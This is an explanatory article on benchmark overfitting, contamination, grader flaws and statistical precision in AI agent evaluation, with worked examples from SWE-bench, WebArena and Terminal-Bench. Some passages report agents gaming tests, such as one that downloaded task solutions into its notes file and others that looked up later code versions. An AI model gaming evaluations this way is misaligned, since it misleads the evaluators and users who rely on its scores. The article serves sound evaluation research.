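# Benchmark overfitting and small test sets in AI agent evaluation

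## What does an agent benchmark measure, and why are some tasks held out?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, to work towards a goal over many steps. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for checking whether the agent completed each one. The main result is usually the share of tasks completed. Benchmark overfitting happens when developers raise that share in ways that do not carry over to new tasks of the same kind. This is a particular worry with agents because many of their benchmarks are small and public, so a developer can read every task and often every answer.

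Three benchmarks come up repeatedly in this subject. SWE-bench Verified, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), has 500 real issues from Python projects that human reviewers judged fair. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has 812 tasks on self-hosted imitations of a shop, a forum and other common kinds of website. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights.

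### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers write a program around it called a harness (or scaffold). The harness supplies the prompts, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, and it repeats this until the model stops or the budget runs out. SWE-Agent, a well-known coding harness, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editing tool that flags code errors and a command for searching a directory. The difference between an agent and a plain model is a matter of degree. According to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), a system is more of an agent when its environment is more complex, when it needs less supervision and when the model itself decides more of what happens next.

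An agent's score depends heavily on its harness. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 completed 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, with one early harness and 28.3% with another. The harness also affects newer models' scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re swapped the harness on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, while keeping the OpenAI model fixed. Accuracy fell by as much as 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the second harness was mostly just slower. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. SWE-bench keeps a separate "Bash Only" ranking for comparing models.

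### Two tasks, from instruction to verdict

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and the whole codebase from before the bug fix. It does not see the tests used to grade its work. A sensible agent would search for the function, run the failing example, change a few lines and run the example again. Its output is a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

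The grader, which decides whether the agent completed the task, applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it; here it includes a check that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the right expression. The second group passed both before and after the fix, and checks whether the patch broke something else. Every test in both groups has to pass, and there is no partial credit. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the original benchmark, describes a model that edited the correct function in Sphinx, a documentation generator, but wrote the change as if a certain setting were always on. One test ran with the setting off and failed, so the whole task counted as a failure.

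A web task has the same parts. In WebArena, one task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent sees the page's address and its contents, either as a screenshot or as a text outline, which can number every button and field. It responds with an action such as `click [1582]`, the browser carries this out, and the agent sees the resulting page. If it succeeds, it eventually finds the New York forum, fills in the form and submits it. The grader checks only the latest post, not the steps that led to it. The post's address must contain `/f/nyc` and its body must contain "a car in NYC".

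Simple matching of this kind works because WebArena's sites don't change. On live websites, prices and schedules do change, and He and colleagues could write a stable reference answer for only 22.3% of their tasks. They therefore had people judge the agent's work from its screenshots and actions. They also tested GPT-4V, a model that can read images, as a cheaper judge, and it agreed with the human verdict 85.3% of the time.

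### The score as an estimate

Suppose a benchmark has *n* tasks, and write *y*ᵢ = 1 if the agent completes task *i* and 0 if it does not. With one attempt at each task the score, known as pass@1, is

score = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*.

The score describes how the agent did on *n* old tasks on one occasion. Hardly anyone needs an agent to fix SymPy bugs that volunteers fixed years ago, so the score usually matters as an estimate of *p*, the probability that the agent would complete a new task from some wider population. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while the evidence for a difference in generalized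 accuracy is weak, because another draw of questions might have favoured the other model.

SWE-bench Verified represents a narrower population of tasks than software engineering as a whole, roughly "small, clearly described fixes to popular open-source Python projects". Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects and kept the 2,294 that maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that came with tests that failed without the change. OpenAI's reviewers then removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half the remaining tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, about 90% would take an experienced engineer under an hour, and half date from 2020 or earlier. A bank with a large private Java codebase is interested in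 a different population. If the agent does badly there, the cause may be distribution shift, a difference between the tasks used in development and the tasks met later, rather than overfitting.

Naming the population also determines what counts as a new task. For WebArena, a new task could be another question on the same imitation forum or any task on a website the agent has never visited. Kapoor and colleagues found it hard to tell which the benchmark's creators meant. An agent might do well on the first kind of task and badly on the second, and the published score would not show the difference.

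### Development tasks, held-out tasks and a lookup table

Machine learning researchers have long estimated performance on new cases by splitting the data in two, which Hardt (2025) calls the field's "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Agent developers may inspect and tune on one part, the development set, as much as they like. They keep the other part, the held-out set, away from development and use it only to estimate performance on new work.

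Some tasks are held out because an agent can score well on public tasks by storing their solutions. In an extreme case, an agent could contain a table of the identifiers and solutions for 100 public tasks. Given a task, it looks up the identifier and prints the matching solution, or prints nothing if the identifier is missing. This agent would score 100% on the public tasks and 0% on 100 new tasks from the same population.

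| Agent | 100 public tasks | 100 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table only | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary agent | 40% | 40% |
| Ordinary agent plus 20 stored solutions | 52% | 40% |

The third agent in the table is the more realistic worry. It can solve 40% of tasks on its own, and it also has stored solutions to 20 public tasks picked at random. It passes those 20 and 40% of the remaining 80, for a total of 52. If an agent's real success rate is *g* and it has stored solutions for a share *m* of the public tasks, its expected public score is *g* + *m*(1 − *g*). The inflation, *m*(1 − *g*), is largest for weak agents. The same 20 stored solutions would add only 2 points to the score of an agent that really solves 90%. These figures assume the stored tasks are random, but developers tend to study the tasks their agent fails. Storing solutions to 20 of those would raise the 40% agent's score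 to 60%.

On the public column alone, the lookup table ranks first and the 52% agent ranks above an equally capable rival. Scores on the new tasks correct both rankings, because those tasks had no influence on how anyone built the agents. New tasks must come from the intended population and be unavailable to developers, and agent benchmarks often fail to meet one of these requirements. Most of the 17 that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed had no suitable held-out set. SWE-bench shows how this can happen even when a benchmark's authors are careful. Jimenez and colleagues trained their own model on examples from 37 projects that do not appear in the benchmark, so the benchmark tasks were properly held out for that model. They then released the tasks, as benchmark authors normally do, and every later developer could use them for tuning.

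### Four reasons why a score can exceed real success

It helps to split the error in two. Let *p* again be the rate at which the agent would satisfy the grader on new tasks, and let *u* be the rate at which its work would satisfy a user. Then

score − *u* = (score − *p*) + (*p* − *u*).

Chance, selection through tuning, and contamination all affect the first bracketed term. The second is the mismatch between what the grader accepts and what users need.

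An agent's score can differ from its true success rate by chance, even when nobody has done anything wrong. An agent with a true success rate of 40% will score 50% or more on a set of 50 tasks about one time in ten, and 30% or less about as often. Using more tasks reduces this error.

Selection through tuning occurs when a developer changes a prompt, reruns the same tasks and keeps the change if the score rises. Some of these changes are real improvements. Others raise the score by chance or because they fit a quirk of one task. Chance lowers scores as often as it raises them, but a developer who keeps only the changes that raised the score keeps mostly the errors that inflate it.

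Contamination is a model's exposure to the tasks or their solutions, and it can happen during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a Django task whose hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Contamination can also happen during the test. NIST describes agents on SWE-bench Verified that found information about later versions of the code by searching the project's recorded history.

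A grader can also accept answers that a user would reject. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a WebArena task that asked for the duration of a route. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader marked it right even though the correct answer was 63 minutes. In coding, this typically happens when the tests cover too little, so an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a later and harder coding benchmark.

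Only contamination and selection through tuning count as overfitting here. Both raise the score on particular tasks without improving success on new ones, so a properly held-out set exposes them. It doesn't expose a lax grader, because the grader will be just as lax on new tasks.

Graders also fail good solutions. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking task where its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, but the grader failed it. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while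 their ranking barely changed.

These categories can overlap. When a test requires a name that the task description omits, a capable agent with no inside knowledge fails, while an agent whose model has memorized the original fix passes. OpenAI found evidence of this advantage. The same broken task can therefore understate one agent's ability and overstate another's, and repairing graders also removes some of the benefit of contamination.

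### Why agents are more exposed than bare models

A bare model can pick up a test task only through training, where the task is a tiny part of the text and may have little effect on the model. A harness is made of code and prose, so its developer can write the answer directly into it. This is why Kapoor and colleagues consider overfitting a much more serious problem for agent benchmarks than contaminated training data is for language models. They add that a lookup table is feasible for a benchmark with only a few hundred tasks.

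People have tried this. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* lists a company that stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program file and later apologised publicly. Another company uploaded each task's test folder with its agent, which it said was an accident. A third agent started by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), AI agents have to build other agents, and the automated auditor's instructions include searching for lookup tables like the one in the example above, with patches stored under task identifiers or commands stored under task names.

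These cases are easy to condemn once found, but most benchmark-specific knowledge in a harness is milder and may be there in good faith. The web agent STeP, for example, has fixed procedures written for the kinds of tasks in WebArena. One of them reaches a user's profile by adding a set ending to the site's address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses.

Even one sentence of general advice in a prompt can tune an agent to a benchmark without the developer realising. Zhou and colleagues included some impossible tasks in WebArena, and at first told their agents to stop if a task seemed impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. Removing it raised GPT-4's success on possible tasks from 8.63% to 13.02% and lowered its success on impossible ones from 77.78% to 44.44%. The overall score rose from 11.70% to 14.41%. These figures imply that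 only about 4% of the tasks were impossible. If the share had been above roughly 12%, removing the instruction would have lowered the overall score. A developer who chooses the wording by the overall score is therefore tuning the agent to WebArena's mix of tasks, which may differ from the mix that users bring.

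## How precisely can a small set of tasks measure an agent?

Even without tuning, contamination or grading faults, chance makes an agent's score differ from *p*, its success rate on new tasks. If the tasks are drawn independently and at random from the intended population, the standard error is the typical size of this difference.

Its formula follows from the definition of the score. Each result *y*ᵢ equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) is *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent results add up, so the number of tasks passed has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get the score divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The standard error is the square root:

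SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The true success rate *p* is unknown, so analysts use the observed score in its place to calculate the standard error. With many tasks, possible scores follow a bell curve around *p*, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. An agent that scores 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, and a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points. On 50 tasks, the standard error is 5.7 points and the interval is about ±11 points, so the true rate could be 70% or 90%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. An interval of ±1 point at 80% would take about 6,100 tasks.

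### Where the formula breaks down

If an agent passes all 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. The formula also fails when success rates are near zero. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 long tasks in business software. The two best models completed four tasks each, and Kimi K2.6 completed one. For Kimi, the formula gives an interval from −0.9% to 2.8%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

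Even away from these extremes, the intervals are too narrow when *n* is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the standard "95%" interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Smaller sets did worse in the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), where a closely related interval contained the true rate 88% of the time with 50 results and 72% with 15. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed results, did about as badly.

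The Wilson interval stayed close to 95% at every size in those simulations. It contains every value of *p* for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that value of *p* instead of from the score. For an observed score *s* and *z* = 1.96, its ends are

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

An agent that passes 50 out of 50 tasks gets an interval from 93% to 100%. On SaaS-Bench, Kimi's interval is 0.2% to 5.2% and the best models' interval is 1.5% to 9.3%, so they overlap a good deal. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which initially treats all success rates as equally likely. After *S* passes in *n* tasks, the Bayesian interval comes from a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution. Both take a line or two of code, so there is little reason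 to use the standard formula on small benchmarks.

### Comparing two agents task by task

Most readers of a leaderboard want to know which of two agents is better. If the agents had attempted different tasks, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large as for a single score. For two agents near 80% on 50 tasks each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±16 points.

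Usually, though, both agents attempt the same tasks, so their scores can be compared in pairs, task by task. A task that is hard for both agents lowers both scores without changing the difference between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is typically about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Pairing therefore removes the factor of √2.

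When two agents attempt the same *n* pass/fail tasks, only the tasks that one passes and the other fails can distinguish them. Let *b* be the number that only agent A passes and *c* the number that only agent B passes. The gap between their scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. If the agents are equally good, each of these *b* + *c* tasks is as likely to favour A as B, like a fair coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that *b* + *c* fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed results. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

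The evidence for A is strongest when it wins all *m* disagreements. The p-value is then 2 × (1/2)^*m*, where the 2 allows for an equally lopsided result in B's favour. Five disagreements give 0.0625 and six give 0.031. A must therefore pass at least six tasks that B fails, so the smallest gap that can be significant is 6/*n*. The minimum is 1.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 12 points on a set of 50. It is 9.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. No agent passed more than four tasks on SaaS-Bench, so no difference between two agents there can be significant.

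When two agents attempt the same tasks, each usually solves some that the other fails. If B solves five tasks that A fails, A must solve at least 15 that B fails for the p-value to drop below 0.05. On 48 tasks, that is a gap of nearly 21 percentage points.

### How much existing benchmarks can resolve

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) applies this test to the public records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents on several benchmarks. Its main case is SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, with 48 usable tasks and 34 usable agent runs. The floor there is 12.5 points. The paper also simulates statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. One agent has to be 20.7 points better than another for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on these 48 tasks.

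| Benchmark | Tasks | Floor, 6/*n* (points) | Gap for 80% power (points) | Pairs the test cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 21.9% |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 32.4% |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 100% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 40.1% |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 67.5% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 100% |

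On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the best run beat the worst by 15.2 points, or five tasks. No pair of agents could have passed the significance test, so the leaderboard order is compatible with all of them being equally good. Srinivasan and Menzies counted only exact matches as passes there, and a grader that gave partial credit might separate some pairs. The gap needed to pass also depends on how often two agents each solve tasks the other fails. This happens more often on TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, than on the SWE-bench subset, so TAU-bench Airline needs a gap almost ten points larger despite having two more tasks.

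The last column corrects for the number of comparisons. The 34 SWE-bench runs make 561 pairs, and if all the agents were equally good, up to about 28 pairs would appear significantly different at the 5% level by chance. Srinivasan and Menzies used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the differences declared significant. The correction explains little of the result, because 36.9% of the SWE-bench pairs were unresolved even without it.

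These results matter when the higher-scoring agent costs more. The top SWE-bench run cost $171. Another cost $34 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the statistical test could not distinguish that seven-task difference from chance. This does not show that the cheaper agent is as good. Srinivasan and Menzies could show that scores differed by less than 10 points for only 4.8% of the pairs. For most of the unresolved pairs, the data are compatible both with no difference and with one large enough to matter to a buyer.

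Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose one agent is really 5 points better than another. A test on 48 tasks will usually miss this difference, and when it does find a significant lead for the better agent, the observed gap must be at least 12.5 points, two and a half times the real one. A developer who reports only significant improvements on a small benchmark will therefore overstate them, and picking the best of many variants can inflate them further.

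### Running the same agent again

An agent can also score differently each time it runs the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running twelve agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The agents combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Qwen3-32B with one of the harnesses scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%.

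Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agent's runs consistent. At that setting the model should always pick the most likely token (a word or piece of a word), but rounding and the way servers batch requests still introduce small differences, and an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. In one Django task, two such runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

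Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. But these run counts apply to a difference on the same 500 tasks and don't account for uncertainty about whether the improvement would appear on other tasks.

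### What more runs can and cannot fix

The two kinds of noise can be written in one formula. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that the agent passes task *i*, which is near 1 for some tasks and near 0 for others. If the agent attempts every task *K* times, the variance of its average score is

(variance of *q* across tasks)/*n* + (average of *q*(1 − *q*))/(*nK*).

The variance of an agent's score comes partly from the choice of tasks and partly from differences between runs of the same task. Only adding tasks reduces the first part, while adding either tasks or runs per task reduces the second. With one run per task, the two parts add up to *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the agent's average success rate and *n* is the number of tasks, so the ordinary standard error already includes both.

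Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5% with the simpler harness, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The ordinary standard error for one run is 2.15 points. An unlimited number of runs would remove the noise between runs, but would lower the standard error only to about 1.85 points, a reduction of one seventh. On a random 50 of these tasks, unlimited runs would lower it from 6.8 points to 5.9. For estimating how well a single agent would do on new tasks, money is therefore better spent on more tasks than on more runs.

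In comparisons between similar agents, the difficulty of the tasks largely cancels, and most of the remaining noise is run noise. In an example from Wang, two training runs started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified along the way. Noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth as large as run noise. With one attempt per task, the difference between the two models was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised it to 3.5. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

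Some published error bars include only run noise, and Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for this. Such error bars are appropriate if only those particular tasks matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are all published, but are misleading otherwise. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly and another answers 52, and both give the same answers every time. There is no run noise, but another set of questions could easily reverse the two-question lead.

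A related mistake is to count repeated runs as extra tasks. Ten runs on each of 50 tasks give 500 results, but still only 50 tasks. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents use memory, avoids this mistake. It runs each of its 60 scored tasks three times and treats the 180 results as 60 independent units. In one comparison, 21 disagreements favoured one system and 15 the other, which gave a p-value of 0.52. Treating the 36 disagreements as independent would have given about 0.41. Neither is significant, but with a larger lead, the mistake could have made a non-significant result look significant.

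### Tasks that come in groups

The standard error also assumes that tasks are independent, and many benchmarks draw them in groups from a few repositories or websites. If an agent has trouble with a site's date picker, it may fail many of the tasks on that site for the same reason. Let *m* be the number of tasks per group and ρ the correlation between results within a group. The effective number of tasks is roughly

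*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

WebVoyager's 643 tasks come from 15 websites, about 43 from each. If ρ, the correlation between results on tasks from the same website, were only 0.05, the 643 tasks would carry about as much information as 208 independent ones, and confidence intervals would be almost 1.8 times as wide. SWE-bench Verified's tasks are less evenly distributed across their sources, with a large share from Django. Brand and Denain found that the five largest of its twelve repositories supply over 80% of the tasks, while the five smallest supply about 8%.

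How much grouping among tasks reduces precision depends on the data and on the intended population. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, has 84 tasks, some of which share a game world. The average correlation within a world was zero, so grouping did not reduce precision. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from twelve repositories. If the agent's new work will come from the same twelve, differences between them are not a source of error, because another sample of tasks would contain the same repositories. Those differences do add error when the agent is meant for other codebases, and the benchmark is then in some respects a sample of twelve. Analysts can correct the standard error for grouping, but Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction still gives intervals that are too narrow on small data sets. A Bayesian model with a separate success rate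 for each group did better.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recalculated the scores of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified with equal weight for each repository. Some scores moved by as much as 12 points. Huang also compared the ten submissions with the highest ordinary scores in pairs, defining a clear winner as one with a lead of at least 2 points and a 95% interval that excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs, five had a clear winner regardless of the weighting, one had a result that depended on the weighting, and 39 were too close to call. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

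That result is partly due to the weighting. Equal weights give a repository with a handful of tasks as much influence as Django, which makes the scores much less precise. One of the two submissions tied at 79.2% got a reweighted score of 76.8%, with an interval from 69.0% to 83.3%, about twice as wide as the ordinary interval. Some of the 39 pairs may also be close because the agents are about equally good, in which case more tasks would not produce a winner. But ordinary weights would not separate the scores in Huang's examples from the top of the list either, since 79.2% and 78.8% differ by only two tasks.

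### Computing resources

Differences in hardware can shift scores by amounts that standard errors don't include. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with the same harness and tasks, under six settings for computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processor use.

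Giving the agent up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Crashes and similar errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the agent could use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages, and the score rose by almost 4 points. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a full set of data science libraries and run out of memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch and avoid this problem. Changing the limits can therefore change which model does better.

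In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory had a smaller effect, raising the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups are known to match. Adding tasks or runs would not correct a difference caused by mismatched setups, only measure it more precisely. The remedy is to run both agents on the same setup, or at least to publish the resource limits. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and now allows eight hours per task, so that current models seldom run out of time.

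Version 4.0 also dropped eight tasks, two of them because every recent model solved them five times out of five. This raises the 6/*n* floor from 8.1 to 9.1 points. But six one-sided disagreements are still enough to separate two agents, and removing a task that every agent passes doesn't make those disagreements harder to get, because such a task can never produce one.

### Can a small, well-chosen subset do the job?

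The same reasoning is an argument for small benchmarks, since evaluators could save a lot of money by skipping any tasks that do little to show which agent is better. Running one agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified costs a median of $163, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). Ndzomga proposes keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. Agents' results vary most on these tasks, because the variance *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the pass rate *p* is 50%.

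Ndzomga tested the rule on eight benchmarks, using one group of agents to choose the tasks and then ranking other agents, including some with harnesses not found in the first group. The rule removed 44–70% of the tasks. The best selection methods gave rankings that correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the full benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports that a 40-task subset kept 25 entries in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.94. Almost any subset of that size did nearly as well if it was balanced across the abilities being tested.

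These results are less reassuring about agents with similar scores. For Kendall's τ, (τ + 1)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order. Twenty-five entries make 300 pairs, so a τ of 0.94 means that about nine are reversed. Most of the 300 are easy to order because they compare a strong agent with a weak one. The reversals will mostly be among agents next to each other in the ranking, and only 24 pairs are that close. In Ndzomga's hardest test, with unfamiliar harnesses, about one pair in ten was reversed.

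Another problem is that these studies check the subset against the ranking on the full benchmark, which is itself uncertain. Because the subset's tasks are part of the full set, a lucky result on one of them raises the agent's position in both rankings. High agreement therefore shows that the subset reproduces the leaderboard, but not that either ranking would hold up on new tasks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how rankings can look stable when many pairs of agents are unresolved. It estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between agents, for 22 benchmarks. For fixed combinations of model and harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. This is compatible with Srinivasan and Menzies's results because reliability depends on how widely the agents are spread. If their true success rates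 had a standard deviation of 20 points, a 50-task test with a standard error of 5.7 points would have a reliability of about 0.93 but could not separate two agents 5 points apart.

Reliability was much lower, from 0.15 to 0.84, when the aim was to rank the underlying models regardless of harness. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise it by less than 0.10, because most leaderboards try only two or three harnesses and some models work better with one harness than another. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability for ranking models across varied work from 0.44 to 0.75. This is a good reason to use fewer tasks from each benchmark if doing so makes room for more benchmarks.

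Subsets are worse at estimating agents' scores than at ranking agents. Ndzomga found that predictions of the full score became much less accurate for unfamiliar agents, while the rankings held up. Random subsets also vary from draw to draw. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026), the best of the simple selection methods could be off by 35% in its worst draw when it kept 5% of the tasks, and by 11% when it kept 30%. Filtering by difficulty distorts cost estimates too. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty, so a subset without the hardest tasks understated the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%.

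Once agents pass a fair share of a benchmark's tasks, luck affects which ones they pass, and the usual statistics apply. Some people defend very small benchmarks by arguing that their tasks are too hard to pass by luck. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, since nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved a famous open problem. A small subset is a sensible way to sort agents into strong, middling and weak, or to notice that an update has broken something, but a poor way to choose between the top two.

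### What a sound report contains

The work starts before anyone runs an agent, with a power calculation. For a paired comparison with one attempt per task, let *d* be the share of tasks on which the two agents disagree and δ the true gap between them. The number of tasks needed for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²)/δ².

If two agents disagree on 20% of tasks, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 150 tasks, a 5-point gap about 620, and a 2-point gap about 3,900. A team with 50 tasks therefore can't realistically confirm a 2-point improvement on new work, but it can look for more tasks or test only for larger differences. Repeated attempts reduce the number of tasks needed when much of the disagreement comes from random variation between runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from the statistician Evan Miller in which the smallest detectable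 difference falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and it lists the number of responses per question as a way to gain statistical power.

*OpenGameEval* is a good example of how to report results. It ran each of 13 models 16 times on all 84 tasks and kept every attempt in the results. Its intervals reflect both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. It compares models by their average difference per task, with an interval for that difference, and reports that the smallest gap the benchmark can detect between a typical pair of models is 9.2 points. Without pairing the results by task, the smallest detectable gap would have been 18.3 points. It also checks whether grouping by game world affects the errors.

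*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends printing that detectable gap next to the observed one, so that readers can see whether a 2-point lead is large enough for the test to detect. If a report compares many agents, the correction for multiple comparisons should cover every pair tested. The library *evalci* (2026) applies it to all pairs by default, which makes it harder to leave out the comparisons that failed. Agent reports should also state the harness and the limits on time, memory and processors.

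Authors should also publish the result of every attempt on every task. Outsiders can't run a paired test from two overall scores, because those don't show which tasks the agents disagreed on. With the individual results, they can do the analysis themselves, as Srinivasan and Menzies did with the leaderboard's records.

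## How does reusing the same tasks inflate scores, and when is the effect small?

Standard error formulas assume that the tasks did not influence the agent. A developer who keeps whichever version scored best on them breaks that assumption, and that version's score will tend to be too high even if none of the changes has any effect.

### The best of many variants

Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a prompt, and the agent would complete half of all new tasks with each one. The developer tests each version on 100 tasks, so each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, which is about 59%. The winning version would still score about 50% on new tasks.

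The table gives the expected best score for other cases, again with a true rate of 50% and independent errors.

| Variants tried | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 59% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 66% | 57% |

The inflation shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks and grows slowly with the number of variants tested. Going from 20 variants to 1,000 less than doubles it.

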